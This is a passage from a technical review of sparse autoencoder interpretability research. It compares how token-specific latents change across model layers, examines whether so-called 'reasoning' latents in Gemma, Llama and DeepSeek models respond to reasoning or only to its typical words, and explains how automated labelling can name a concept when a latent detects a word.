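Cho and colleagues report that single-token latents become rarer as models grow, with shares of 1.48% for GPT-2 Small, 0.47% for Gemma-2-2B and 0.14% for Gemma-2-9B. If they divided by the width of one dictionary, as they say, these percentages correspond to 364, 77 and 23 latents. In that case, the figure for Gemma-2-9B is based on 23 latents across 42 dictionaries.

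The GPT-2 dictionaries are also much wider relative to their model, with 32 latents per dimension compared with about seven for Gemma-2-2B and five for Gemma-2-9B. Based on the width trend in GPT-2, this difference alone would lower the share from 1.48% to about 0.9% for Gemma-2-2B and 0.8% for Gemma-2-9B, so width explains some of the decline but not most of it. Cho and colleagues consider the two Gemma models the cleanest comparison because they share a tokenizer and a family of dictionaries. They caution that three models are too few to establish a formula.

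They also report a steeper decline in the first layer, from 1.35% to 0.50% to 0.01%, but these figures seem to come from different detectors. In Gemma-2-2B's first layer, 0.50% is 82 latents, which matches the second detector's count. The strict conditions find only 77 in the whole model. The second detector finds 76 latents, or 0.46%, in Gemma-2-9B's first layer, so the first-layer share hardly falls between the two models when the same detector is used for both.

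Across all layers, the second detector selects 0.62% of latents in Gemma-2-2B and 0.55% in Gemma-2-9B. These figures don't rule out the decline, because the detector's limit of 1% per layer could hide a larger difference. But the only evidence for the decline comes from the gap-ratio rule, which also missed single-word latents in GPT-2.

The same caution applies to the 46-fold difference between Gemma Scope's dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B and Llama Scope. It probably depends on a single latent in Llama Scope, since 23 latents in 16,384 and one in 32,768 would give exactly that ratio. One more latent in Llama Scope would have halved it. The second detector found a share of 0.55% for Gemma-2-9B and 0.27% for Llama Scope, only a twofold difference.

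### From early layers to the middle

The studies agree best on the first half of a model. In trained Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Heap and colleagues found that token entropy rises with depth. (It does not in versions of the models with random weights, which matter more for what labels can show.)

Three latents from their Pythia-6.9B dictionaries show this change. A latent in layer 0 fires on "Security" in its top excerpts. One in layer 8 fires on "Development" in names such as "Economic Development Corporation", and sometimes also on "Authority" when it follows "Development". One in layer 12 fires on "in", on an unusual character, and on pieces of a file path in computer code, and its label is a long list of punctuation and grammatical elements. Entropy rises across the three, but the second latent seems to depend on a phrase, and the third has no obvious meaning.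 Rising entropy is good evidence that latents depend less on single tokens, but weaker evidence that they represent concepts. Still, some high-entropy latents in the trained models do have labels that fit well.

Dooms and Wilhelm found the same trend with a different method. They report that single tokens are the most common triggers in early layers, and pairs of tokens are in later ones. To measure how much context a latent needs, they cut the text that activated it most down to its last token. They then added back earlier tokens one at a time until the latent fired, and noted when it reached 90% of its full activation. At layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, the last few tokens were enough to make every latent fire. At layer 10, some latents needed more.

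This test is similar to the one in the 2023 forum post, which removed earlier tokens one by one. Unlike entropy, it would show that a latent for "the" in mathematics, which has low entropy, does not activate on "the" alone. It still can't distinguish a concept from a phrase, because a latent that needs five tokens to activate may just detect five particular words.

In GPT-2, the largest change comes at the start. Cho and colleagues compared the decoder vectors of neighbouring layers and counted how many latents had no close match in the next dictionary. The share was 86.8% between the first and second dictionaries and 16.0% between the second and third. The second dictionary is the first whose vectors include the output of an attention block and an MLP. The change is more gradual in Gemma-2-2B, where 82.8% of latents have no close match at the first step and 51.9% at the second. In later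 layers, fewer than 5% lack one.

Token identity persists after this. Dooms and Wilhelm compared the vector at the last token of a text with the vector for each token on its own. At every layer, the closest match in more than 20% of texts was the vector for the same token or a variant of it, even with Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens.

Boggust and colleagues measured how descriptions of latents change across layers, using 1,000 latents per layer from dictionaries for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. Descriptions have more parts on average in later layers, and fewer latents can be described with only one. Lexemes become less common and fields more common. The pattern is similar in two Gemma dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

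The growth in description length fits Dooms and Wilhelm's finding about pairs. Much of the growth comes from sequences, such as the two-part description of a latent that responds to the fixed phrase "expected to". Alternatives also add length, and they can mean that a latent responds to unrelated things, as in one description in the study that joins clothing with the name "Ernest". A longer description therefore does not necessarily mean a more abstract latent.

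The shift from lexemes to fields is better evidence of abstraction, because a field groups words by meaning, though a field can also be a short list of words. One latent in the study is described only as "days of the week", and the seven day names would predict most of its firings.

The descriptions are also uncertain. When Boggust and colleagues gave the language model different excerpts for the same latent, it wrote an identical description only 33.6% of the time. Random errors like these are more likely to weaken a trend across layers than to create one, so the trend is probably real. But latents that the model can't describe well may well be more common in later layers, and the trend would be less trustworthy if the model tended to write longer descriptions for them.

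### Do late latents follow the next token?

Ma and colleagues found that in Gemma-3-4B, concentration is lowest and normalized entropy highest in the middle layers, so latents in late layers again depend more on particular tokens. They attribute this to late layers specializing in predicting the next token. In the trained Pythia models, by contrast, entropy keeps rising.

The decoder vectors provide some evidence for this. The table shows how many latents Cho and colleagues' second detector selects at different layers, with the first layer numbered 0.

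| Model | Early peak | Later minimum | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 157 (layer 2) | 51 (layer 19) | 101 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 157 (layer 4) | 42 (layers 25 and 26) | 141 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 328 (layer 1) | 1 (layer 31) | 1 |

The counts rise again in the Gemma 2 models but not in Llama. This is probably because Gemma uses the same matrix for embeddings and output scores, which lets the detector pick up late latents that predict a token, like the one for "al". Llama-3.1-8B has separate matrices, so the detector would miss such latents. Comparing Llama's decoder vectors with its output matrix would test this explanation. If late latents in Llama also promote single tokens, the count with this comparison should rise towards the last layer.

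The pattern is less clear in Gemma-3-1B, which also shares one matrix. With Gemma Scope, the count is lowest in layer 2, at 56, and highest in layer 8, at 150, then stays between 114 and 148 in later layers. With the BatchTopK dictionaries, the count falls from 236 in the first layer to 25 in layer 5, then climbs to 166 in layer 23. The dictionary therefore affects how the count changes across layers as well as the number of latents.

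*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) also finds a closer link to the output in deeper layers. It applies the logit lens to latents associated with one language. Latents in shallow layers promote generic tokens or a mixture of languages, while those in deeper layers increasingly promote coherent vocabulary from one language. Some of this trend may come from the logit lens itself, which ignores the layers between the latent and the output and is therefore less reliable for early latents, which have more layers after them.

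So late latents seem more closely linked to the next token. Ma and colleagues measured whether a latent's activation is concentrated on a few current tokens, which doesn't follow from a close link to the next token. A latent that predicts "al" after "et" has low entropy because it nearly always fires on "et", but one that predicts a full stop can fire on thousands of different words, so its entropy is high even though its effect on the output is simple.

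*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes another example, "alphabet" latents, which fire very often and promote large sets of tokens that begin with the same character. Many different words can come before a word that begins with "m", so such a latent should have high entropy over the current token despite its clear effect on the next one.

Ma and colleagues' explanation would therefore work only if many late latents make predictions that depend on one particular preceding token. This is possible, since fixed phrases and word endings are common in text, but their concentration figures don't show it. A better test would compute each latent's entropy over the current token and, separately, over the next token. If late latents correspond to the next token, entropy over the next token should fall towards the end of the model, regardless of how entropy over the current token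 changes. None of these studies reports that comparison.

The difference between Pythia and Gemma could also come from the studies' methods. Heap and colleagues used web text and only the strongest excerpts, while Ma and colleagues used solutions to mathematics problems and counted all activation. They also used different types of dictionary. The choice of text alone can have a large effect. At layer 17 of Gemma-3-4B, the average concentration of 100 latents selected as candidates for "reasoning" was 0.40 on the mathematics texts and 0.64 on a set of general questions and answers. Across layers 17, 22 and 27, the averages on the mathematics texts varied less, from 0.40 to 0.54. The general text gave higher concentration in all seven combinations of model and layer that Ma and colleagues tested.

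Ma and colleagues selected the hundred candidates separately for each set of texts, so some of the difference may come from using different latents rather than different text. Still, a curve from one kind of text doesn't establish how latents change with depth in general. Running Pythia and Gemma on the same text, with the same measure, would show whether the late return of concentration is a property of the model.

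### Which figures can be compared

The table below gives the main counts, and the last column gives each one as a share of the latents that the study examined. For Cho and colleagues' strict counts, this share is much smaller than the published percentage.

| Study | Model | Layer | What counts | Share reported | Share of latents examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | all 12 | one complete word dominates the top activations | 1.48% | 0.12% |
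| Cho and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | all 12 | looser thresholds, any token | 29.2% | 2.4% |
| Cho and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | first | one complete word dominates | 1.35% | 1.35% |
| Cho and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | all 26 | one complete word dominates | 0.47% | 0.02% |
| Cho and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | all 42 | one complete word dominates | 0.14% | 0.003% |
| Cho and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | all 32 | decoder vector close to one embedding, at most 1% per layer | 0.27% | 0.27% |
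| Dooms and Wilhelm | GPT-2 Small | general estimate | reconstructs a common single token | 35–45% | 35–45% |
| Dooms and Wilhelm | GPT-2 Small | general estimate | reconstructs a common pair | almost 70% | almost 70% |
| Dooms and Wilhelm | GPT-2 Small | 8 | fires on some token alone | 76% | 76% |
| Dooms and Wilhelm | GPT-2 Small | 8 | hand label names a single token (21 latents) | 9 of 21 | 43% |
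| Ma and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | 17 | over half of activation on 30 tokens (100 selected latents) | 32% or 63%, depending on the text | 32% or 63% |

The strict counts are comparable if they use the same denominator, but they measure both how often a latent responds to one word and how often one unusually strong activation stands out. The figures for layer 8 of GPT-2 are also comparable, because they come from applying different definitions to the same dictionary. The Llama share is comparable only with the second detector's shares for the Gemma models, 0.62% and 0.55%. Ma and colleagues selected latents that respond more to reasoning texts, so we can infer little from their percentages about the rest of the dictionary.

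None of these rows measures how common contextual concept latents are. Subtracting the token latents from 100% doesn't give their share either, because the remainder also includes latents for phrases, latents for positions in a text and latents with no clear pattern. A 2026 census that examined this directly classified 17.2% of latents as high-level. A later section compares that figure with results from other training methods.

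## Testing whether a few words are enough: the case of "reasoning" latents

Some language models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and several research groups have reported latents that represent this reasoning. Such a latent would be an unusually abstract contextual concept latent, because a model can reason about any subject in many different words. Ma and colleagues, who also measured token concentration in Gemma 3, tested whether these latents respond to reasoning or only to the words that usually come with it.

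### How researchers find "reasoning" latents

The usual method is to compare text that contains written-out reasoning with text that doesn't, and to select the latents that are more active on the reasoning. Ma and colleagues found their candidates in this way. They used two sets of reasoning texts, one on hard mathematics problems and one on questions about general subjects. Their other text came from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and reference works. They recorded each latent's highest activation anywhere in each 64-token text. They measured the difference with Cohen's *d*:

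$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar a_{\text{other}}}{s}$$

The numerator is the difference between the two average activations, and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation, which measures how much activations vary within each group. If a latent averages 30 on reasoning text and 12 on other text, and $s$ is 20, then *d* is 0.9. For each combination of model, layer and reasoning set, Ma and colleagues kept the 100 latents with the highest *d*. The average *d* for each set of 100 was between 0.68 and 1.04, so the candidates do separate the two kinds of text.

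But written-out reasoning also contains words such as "wait", "but" and "let" much more often than other text does, and a latent for one of these words could separate the two kinds of text just as well. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two sentences. "Please wait by the entrance" contains "wait" but no reasoning. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" describes a change of plan without using "wait".

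The candidates also depend heavily on the choice of reasoning texts. A latent for reasoning in general should rank high on both sets of texts, but in the Gemma 3 models the two lists of 100 candidates shared only 11 to 32 latents. This is more than chance would produce, since two random lists would share fewer than one on average. Still, most candidates seem to respond to something specific to one set.

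*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) identifies a possible confound besides vocabulary, the completeness of a solution. It concludes that its latents' ability to separate solutions is not enough to show reasoning structure.

### Three requirements for a reasoning latent

Ma and colleagues accept a latent as a genuine reasoning latent only if it meets three requirements:

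- **Reasoning specificity:** it fires reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text.
- **Non-spurious correlation:** it doesn't fire on other text just because that text contains phrases such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
- **Semantic invariance:** it keeps firing when a paraphrase changes the vocabulary and style but keeps the reasoning.

Testing all three takes text in which the words and the reasoning come apart. The table shows how four imaginary latents would behave:

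| The latent responds to | Reasoning in the usual words | Usual words, no reasoning | Reasoning in other words | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the words | fires | fires | silent | silent |
| the reasoning | fires | silent | fires | silent |
| either one | fires | fires | fires | silent |
| only both together | fires | silent | silent | silent |

The usual method only compares reasoning that uses the usual words with text that has neither the reasoning nor the words, and all four latents behave alike in that comparison. Text with the words but no reasoning shows whether the words are enough to make a latent fire, and reasoning written without them shows whether they are necessary.

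### Inserting a latent's words into other text

Token injection tests whether the words are sufficient. Ma and colleagues carried it out in four steps for each candidate:

1. They computed the latent's average activation on every token that occurs at least five times in the reasoning texts, and ranked the tokens by it. They ranked pairs of tokens that occur at least three times and triples that occur at least twice in the same way.
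2. They inserted some of the top-ranked tokens into 500 texts from the Pile, in eight different ways.
3. They compared the latent's activation on these texts with its activation on 500 unmodified ones, again using Cohen's *d*.
4. They classified the latent by the largest *d* that any of the eight ways produced.

Four of the eight ways to add tokens to a text use three single tokens. They put the tokens at the start of the text, spread them through it, substitute them for random words, or add them as a comma-separated list. A fifth inserts two pairs of tokens at random places, and a sixth inserts one triple at a random place. The remaining two insert tokens together with the words that often precede them.

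| Class | Cohen's *d* | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | p < 0.01 |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | p < 0.01 |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | p < 0.05 |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | |

If activations followed a bell curve, a *d* of 0.8 would mean that a random text with insertions has a higher activation than a random unmodified text 71% of the time. A *d* of 0.2 would mean 56%, which is close to the 50% expected if the insertions had no effect.

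The next table shows the share of candidates that are token-driven in the strict sense and the share that respond at least weakly. DeepSeek-R1-8B is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to reason at length.

| Model | Layer | Mathematics: token-driven | Mathematics: at least weakly | General: token-driven | General: at least weakly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 17 | 54% | 79% | 47% | 83% |
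| Gemma-3-12B | 22 | 23% | 45% | 33% | 56% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 27 | 38% | 75% | 29% | 64% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 17 | 58% | 90% | 46% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22 | 63% | 90% | 47% | 78% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27 | 66% | 89% | 39% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 19 | 46% | 77% | 25% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 37% | 83% | 26% | 67% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21 | 8% | 46% | 6% | 43% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 2% | 56% | 1% | 43% |

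In the main experiments (the first seven rows), 45–90% of candidates respond at least weakly, and 23–66% are token-driven. Across all 14 lists, an average of 44% are token-driven and 26% are context-dependent.

The abstract gives a range of 45–90% for all 22 configurations, but that range covers only these 14. The full range is 43–96%. The upper end comes from two runs on Gemma-3-4B that ranked candidates by measures other than Cohen's *d*, and the lower end comes from the Gemma 2 models, where few candidates are token-driven and insertion has an average effect below 0.3. The strict share therefore runs from 1% to 66%, and a single figure for "reasoning" latents in general would mean little.

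The measurements themselves seem reliable. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, repeated the procedure for DeepSeek-R1-8B with the mathematics set. They put 46, 12, 21 and 21 latents in the four classes, from token-driven to context-dependent, while the original counts were 46, 12, 19 and 23. Only the size of the initial difference between reasoning and other text did not match, and they attribute this to a difference in normalization.

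### What the injection classes can hide

Counting only the strongest of eight insertions lets in few latents by chance. With 500 texts in each group, an unresponsive latent is unlikely to reach a *d* of 0.2 on any one insertion, and across all eight insertions, fewer than one such latent in 100 should get into the weakest class.

The more serious problem is that the strongest insertion may add context as well as individual tokens, so a latent that responds to "need to" but not to "need" can count as token-driven. Such a latent is a lexical detector but not a token-identity latent. Ma and colleagues report the details for only one configuration, Gemma-3-12B at layer 22. Such cases are not common there, since putting three separate tokens at the start of the text worked best for 69.7% of latents.

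They also compared the altered texts only with unmodified ones. Any three stray words at the start of a passage might disturb some latents. Inserting three equally common words that the latent doesn't respond to would have measured this effect.

A significant effect can also be small compared with the latent's response to real reasoning. In the same configuration, the candidates' median activation rose from 26 to 69 after insertion, compared with 144 on reasoning text, so insertion closed only about a third of the gap. The average rose from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text, which Ma and colleagues describe as parity, but a few very large values dominate these averages. Of the 14 lists, this one has the smallest share of candidates that respond to insertion, so the gap may be smaller in the others.

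These problems mostly make latents look more dependent on words than they are, but the test can also make them look less dependent. Latents 4010 and 13167 in Gemma-3-4B fire on "I" in the phrase "First, I need to", whatever comes next. The injection test classified both as context-dependent, perhaps because it inserts only one triple from the top ten, at a random place. The "context-dependent" category therefore includes detectors of fixed phrases as well as any latents that respond to meaning.

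Lin and colleagues checked the classes with a measure that inserts nothing. For a latent's activation $f$ at one position, they computed how much it would change if the embedding $x_t$ at each position $t$ up to and including that one changed slightly. They then took the entropy of these influences:

$$J_t = \left\lVert \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_t} \right\rVert^2 \qquad p_t = \frac{J_t}{\sum_{t'} J_{t'}} \qquad H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

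They call $H$ the latent's nonlocality. It is zero if only one position matters and 7 bits if 128 positions matter equally. In Gemma-2-2B, a latent for the name "Robert" has a nonlocality of about 1 bit, equivalent to two equally important positions. A latent for expressions of uncertainty has a nonlocality of about 5 bits, equivalent to 32.

In DeepSeek-R1-8B, a randomly chosen context-dependent latent had higher nonlocality than a randomly chosen token-driven one in 73–84% of pairs, depending on the layer. This difference doesn't depend on the details of insertion, but it is modest. At layer 19, the average is 4.68 bits for context-dependent latents and 4.38 bits for token-driven ones, equivalent to about 26 and 21 positions. Even the token-driven candidates normally depend on a good deal of context. A few words can be enough to make one fire, but the surrounding text still affects how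 strongly it fires in ordinary use.

### Searching for counterexamples

Ma and colleagues tested the context-dependent candidates further with a language model, Gemini 3 Pro. Each list contributed up to 20 latents, for a total of 248. The model received a latent's top tokens and its strongest reasoning excerpts, with the activation at each token, and proposed a hypothesis about what the latent detects. It then wrote two kinds of test text:

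- **False positives** contain the supposed pattern but no reasoning. One counts if the latent's highest activation on it is more than half of its maximum on the original reasoning texts.
- **False negatives** are paraphrases of the latent's strongest excerpts that keep the reasoning but change the wording. One counts if the activation stays below a tenth of the threshold for false positives, or 5% of the maximum.

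For a latent that reaches 600 on reasoning text, a false positive must exceed 300 and a false negative must stay below 30. In each round, the language model wrote five candidates of each kind. The search stopped when it had three valid examples of each, or after ten rounds. The model then classified the latent based on all the evidence.

None of the 248 latents qualified as a genuine reasoning latent, and the language model was highly confident in 236 of the rejections. None of the other 126 latents, from the additional models and the two alternative rankings, qualified either.

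Some of the counterexamples are convincing. Latent 928 in Gemma-3-4B fires on an apology that begins "I should have told you sooner", because it responds to phrases in which a speaker says what they should or will do. Latent 444 responds to nouns such as "process" and "topic", and fires on a description of an editor marking up a paragraph. Latent 1148 fires on a plan to "break down the overall problem into smaller subproblems", but not on a paraphrase that begins by splitting "the big task into smaller bits". The paraphrase is still a first-person plan, so only the wording can explain why the latent doesn't fire.

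No latent passed, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because this kind of search can also make a good latent fail. Suppose a latent misses 9% of paraphrases, about the rate Karne measured for English in the middle layers of Gemma-3-27B. Fifty independent attempts would then produce at least three misses 84% of the time. Ma and colleagues don't report running the search on a latent known to follow a concept, which would have shown whether any latent can pass.

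The speed of the search is better evidence. Three quarters of the searches finished within two rounds, after at most ten attempts of each kind. A latent with a 9% miss rate would fail that quickly only about 5% of the time, so most of the candidates must fail on such texts far more often. (The figures on speed cover only 153 latents, and the paper does not explain why the number differs from 248.)

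Lin and colleagues added a control that the search lacks. They compared a latent's activation on a paraphrase with its activation on the original text with the words shuffled, which keeps every word but destroys the meaning. For each version they computed how much of the activation survives:

$$R = \frac{z_{\text{version}} - z_{\text{unrelated}}}{z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{unrelated}}}$$

A latent's score is its median $R$ for paraphrases minus its median $R$ for shuffled text. A latent that keeps 75% of its activation on paraphrases and 40% on shuffled text scores 0.35, while a detector of single words should score below zero. The median score rose steadily from the token-driven class to the context-dependent one. So the latents that injection doesn't explain tend to follow meaning somewhat better than the others, but this doesn't make any of them a reasoning latent.

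### Do the counterexamples contain reasoning?

Several of the texts that Ma and colleagues count as free of reasoning describe someone working out what to do. In one, a prisoner has to hide before the guards return, reach a ventilation shaft and open its grate with a small knife. In another, someone checks whether a car's tyres need air by looking up the recommended pressure. If the latents that fire on these passages represent planning, they are firing correctly, and the result counts against the label "reasoning" but not against "planning".

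Some of the paraphrases have the opposite problem. Latent 491 fires on model outputs that set out what to consider about AI ethics and where to begin. One paraphrase counted as a false negative states only that ethical risks are greatest when developers collect data. It keeps the conclusion but leaves out the deliberation, so a latent for deliberation should not fire on it.

These cases matter because a single latent must follow reasoning of every kind to meet the three requirements. A latent for backtracking, the step in which a model abandons one approach and tries another, would fail the first requirement, since most reasoning text contains no backtracking. Such a latent is also unlikely to become a candidate, because the reasoning sets include only 64 tokens per text and so consist mainly of openings, where a model restates the problem and announces a plan. Of the 20 latents in the list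 that Ma and colleagues document in full, many respond to phrases such as "First, I need to", and none responds to a correction.

Wang and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by testing five narrower relations: causal mechanism, planning, backtracking, conditional assumption and induction. For each relation, they use one set of texts that expresses it without its typical words, and another that contains those words without expressing the relation. These sets match the two middle columns of the table of imaginary latents, so the same experiment can test whether the words are sufficient and whether they are necessary.

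### The case for "reasoning" latents

*I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) gives the best-developed argument that these latents do represent reasoning. Its claim is narrower than the one Ma and colleagues tested, since it reports separate latents for uncertainty, exploration and reflection. Galichin and colleagues trained a dictionary of 65,536 latents on layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-8B, and Ma and colleagues later used the same dictionary.

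Galichin and colleagues start from words on purpose. They chose ten words that are much more frequent in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning than in ordinary solutions to the same problems, and scored each latent by its activity near them:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{\text{near}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{near}}}\,H_i^{0.7} \;-\; \frac{\mu_i^{\text{elsewhere}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{elsewhere}}}$$

Here $\mu_i^{\text{near}}$ is the latent's average activation in a window from two tokens before one of the words to three tokens after it. $H_i$ runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the latent responds equally to all ten words, so the score penalizes a latent that responds only to "wait" but not one that responds to the whole list. Lin and colleagues found that latents with higher scores tend to have slightly lower nonlocality (a correlation of −0.21).

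Galichin and colleagues inspected the 200 latents with the highest scores and judged that 46 fit one of the three kinds of reasoning. They required the concept to be present when the latent fires, but this check doesn't cover text that has the words but no reasoning, or reasoning without the words. Ma and colleagues didn't settle the matter either, because they selected their own 100 candidates from this dictionary and don't report how many of the 46 were among them. Running both tests on the 46 would be the most direct way to resolve the dispute.

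For the second part of the argument, Galichin and colleagues steered the model as it worked on problems by adding a latent's decoder vector to its activations, at twice the latent's maximum activation. The best latent raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 53.3% to 66.7%, and another lengthened the reasoning by up to 20.5%. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) cites this work as "direct evidence that sparse features can expose internal reasoning mechanisms".

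The AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to four more correct answers. The latent that produced it also made the reasoning slightly shorter on all three benchmarks, so longer reasoning can't explain the gain. Galichin and colleagues chose most of the latents in the final comparison for having the best results on another benchmark, MATH-500, so the gains on MATH-500 are partly a result of selection.

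A control experiment by Lin and colleagues casts more doubt on the steering results. They used the same model and dictionary, and the unsteered model scored 86.5% on MATH-500. Amplifying one latent with a high score on Galichin and colleagues' measure added 3.9 points, while slightly amplifying a random fifth of the dictionary's latents added 3.6. Lin and colleagues note that the unsteered model's output sometimes degenerates. In two models without this problem, no form of steering clearly improved accuracy. Much of the gain may therefore come from disturbing a model that would otherwise get stuck, which needn't involve reasoning latents.

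Ma and colleagues' own steering study is too small to add much evidence. They steered Gemma-3-12B with three candidate latents, one at a time. AIME accuracy stayed at 26.7% with one and fell to 20.0% and 10.0% with the others. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6%. They describe the changes as minimal or as degradations, but a fall of 24 points is large. The steering may have damaged the model's output in general, in which case we could learn nothing from the fall about what the latents represent.

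Even a specific and repeatable gain wouldn't show that a latent represents reasoning. As Ma and colleagues point out, amplifying a latent for "wait" makes the model write "wait" more often, and a model that has just written "wait" tends to reconsider. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports a seven-point gain in accuracy from redirecting a model's strategy, but the same explanation could apply, because the latents were first selected for promoting keywords for that strategy.

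Lin and colleagues found a case where steering worked even though most of the latents didn't have the expected meaning. They examined 25 latents that help a model refuse harmful requests hidden inside harmless-looking text. Twenty-one of them fire almost exclusively on the first token of a plain request. Steering with those 21 raised the rate of successful defence from 51% to 91%, while steering with the other four, which respond to content, gave a rate of 50%.

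Galichin and colleagues' third argument is harder to dismiss. They trained a dictionary on the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, then continued training it on other combinations of model and text, and counted how many of the 46 latents had a close match at each stage:

| Model | Text | Share of the 46 latents with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Base | ordinary | 0% |
| Reasoning | ordinary | 0% |
| Base | reasoning | 4% |
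| Reasoning | reasoning | 51–60% |

A latent that responds to "wait" wherever it occurs should already appear when the base model reads reasoning text, because the word is common there. So the result counts against the view that the 46 are all simple token-identity latents. But it fits token-in-context latents just as well as concept latents, since the reasoning model may have learned a new use for "wait" as the start of a correction. A match also requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that a latent whose direction rotated during the model's training would appear missing. Counting matches for ordinary latents from the same dictionary would show how often that happens.

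### When no single latent passes

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single latents that researchers select by comparing activations. They allow that a latent might respond to both a word and some aspect of reasoning, as the imaginary latents in the last two rows of the table do. A model might also, they allow, spread information about reasoning over many latents, or represent it in a nonlinear form that no single direction captures. They don't treat words and reasoning as opposites, since reasoning in text always uses some words. Their theorem about sparsity, which concerns why training would favour a stable cue over varied ways of expressing the same thing, is compatible with a model that represents both words and reasoning.

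The experiments give good evidence that a few words are enough to raise the activation of many "reasoning" latents, at least in Gemma 3 and the two Llama models. The counterexample search suggests that particular wording is also necessary for most of the latents it covered, although some of its paraphrases removed the deliberation along with the words. The search didn't cover the token-driven latents, so these might still fire on reasoning that is worded differently.

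The experiments do not support the further claim that the model has no representation of reasoning, because a dictionary can fail to isolate something the activations contain. In Wang and colleagues' tests, ordinary dictionaries detected backtracking expressed without its usual words in fewer than 5% of cases. A dictionary trained on averages over whole passages, from the same layer of the same model, detected it in 66%.

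## Why a label names a concept when the latent detects words

The "reasoning" latents came from a comparison between two kinds of text. Most latents get their names more simply, from a language model that reads some excerpts and writes a label. The usual argument for believing such a label has three steps:

1. The excerpts on which the latent fires most strongly share a concept.
2. A label that names this concept predicts where the latent fires in new text.
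3. Therefore, the latent represents the concept.

The first two statements can both be true of a latent that only detects a word. A word mostly appears in text about its usual subject, so the excerpts fit both the word and the concept as descriptions of the latent. The standard tests rarely include text for which the two descriptions give different predictions.

### Excerpts that fit two descriptions

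EleutherAI's *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* includes a latent whose label depended on the choice of excerpts. Given the excerpts that activated the latent most strongly, the labelling model labelled it as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Given excerpts from the whole range of activation, it produced a label that also covers "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", from the television show. Buffy has nothing to do with barriers, so the latent seems to respond at least partly to the letters "buff". The second label also mentions zones and cushions, so spelling may not explain everything. The first label scored 0.74 in detection and the second 0.93.

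The excerpts that activate a latent most strongly therefore leave out evidence that would count against a concept label. For this reason, Bricken and colleagues had a person judge latents at evenly spaced levels of activation, and found that weaker activations fit the interpretations less well.

Wider sampling doesn't always help, though. For another latent in EleutherAI's paper, the strongest excerpts led to a label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89. Excerpts from the whole range led to a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, close to guessing.

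The labeller's instructions also affect the label. EleutherAI instructs the labeller to summarize patterns rather than focus on giving examples of important tokens. This is reasonable for a latent that fires on many idioms, but when a latent fires on one word, the pattern is that word. A more capable labeller may not solve the problem, because even a perfect reader can't tell which of two descriptions is right if both fit all the excerpts. In EleutherAI's tests, labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as labels from Llama 3.1 70B, and both were similar to labels written by a person.

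Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gives an example of a label that omits the word its latent fires on. A latent in layer 3 of an 18-layer model fires on "of" in the context of colours, but Anthropic's labelling tool described it as "Color, shade, hue, tint, pigment". Someone who read only this label would expect the latent to fire on "pigment". The label "the word of" would be just as incomplete, because it would omit the colour context.

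In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) name both errors. "Missed Syntax" means the label omits a shared surface pattern, such as a word fragment, and "Missed Context" means it omits a shared topic, domain or tone. Their software has three language models label each latent independently and treats agreement as a sign of reliability. They acknowledge that agreement may also reflect shared biases, so they add three kinds of score and have a person review selected cases. The review is important here because three models given the same ambiguous excerpts could easily agree on the wrong description.

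### What detection and fuzzing compare

Detection tests a label on whole excerpts, while fuzzing tests it on marked tokens within them. In EleutherAI's version, the scoring model receives five shuffled excerpts at a time. In fuzzing, it should accept an excerpt only if every marked token fits the label.

Detection tests whether a label picks out the right kind of text, while fuzzing tests whether it picks out the right token, so a label can do well on one and badly on the other. A latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B has a label about verbs that link a subject to additional information. It scores 0.90 in fuzzing but 0.43 in detection, slightly worse than guessing. The scoring model matched a marked "is" to the label, but so many sentences contain linking verbs that the label did little to help it find the ones where the latent fires.

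A more basic weakness is that the text on which the latent does not fire is usually chosen at random. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* follows a common method, in which the labeller reads the ten sentences on which the latent fires most strongly and the detection test uses ten random sentences on which it does not fire. EleutherAI's paper notes that most latents fire on less than 0.1% of text, so random excerpts can't show whether a latent fires on a token in general or only in one context.

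This problem is worse for rare words. Suppose a word makes up one token in 10,000. A set of 50 random excerpts with 32 tokens each has 1,600 tokens, so the word has only about a 15% chance of appearing in the set. If "the" makes up 5% of tokens, about 80% of the excerpts contain it. Random text can therefore show that the label "the" is too broad for a latent that fires only on "the" in mathematics, but it usually won't reveal the same mistake for a rare word.

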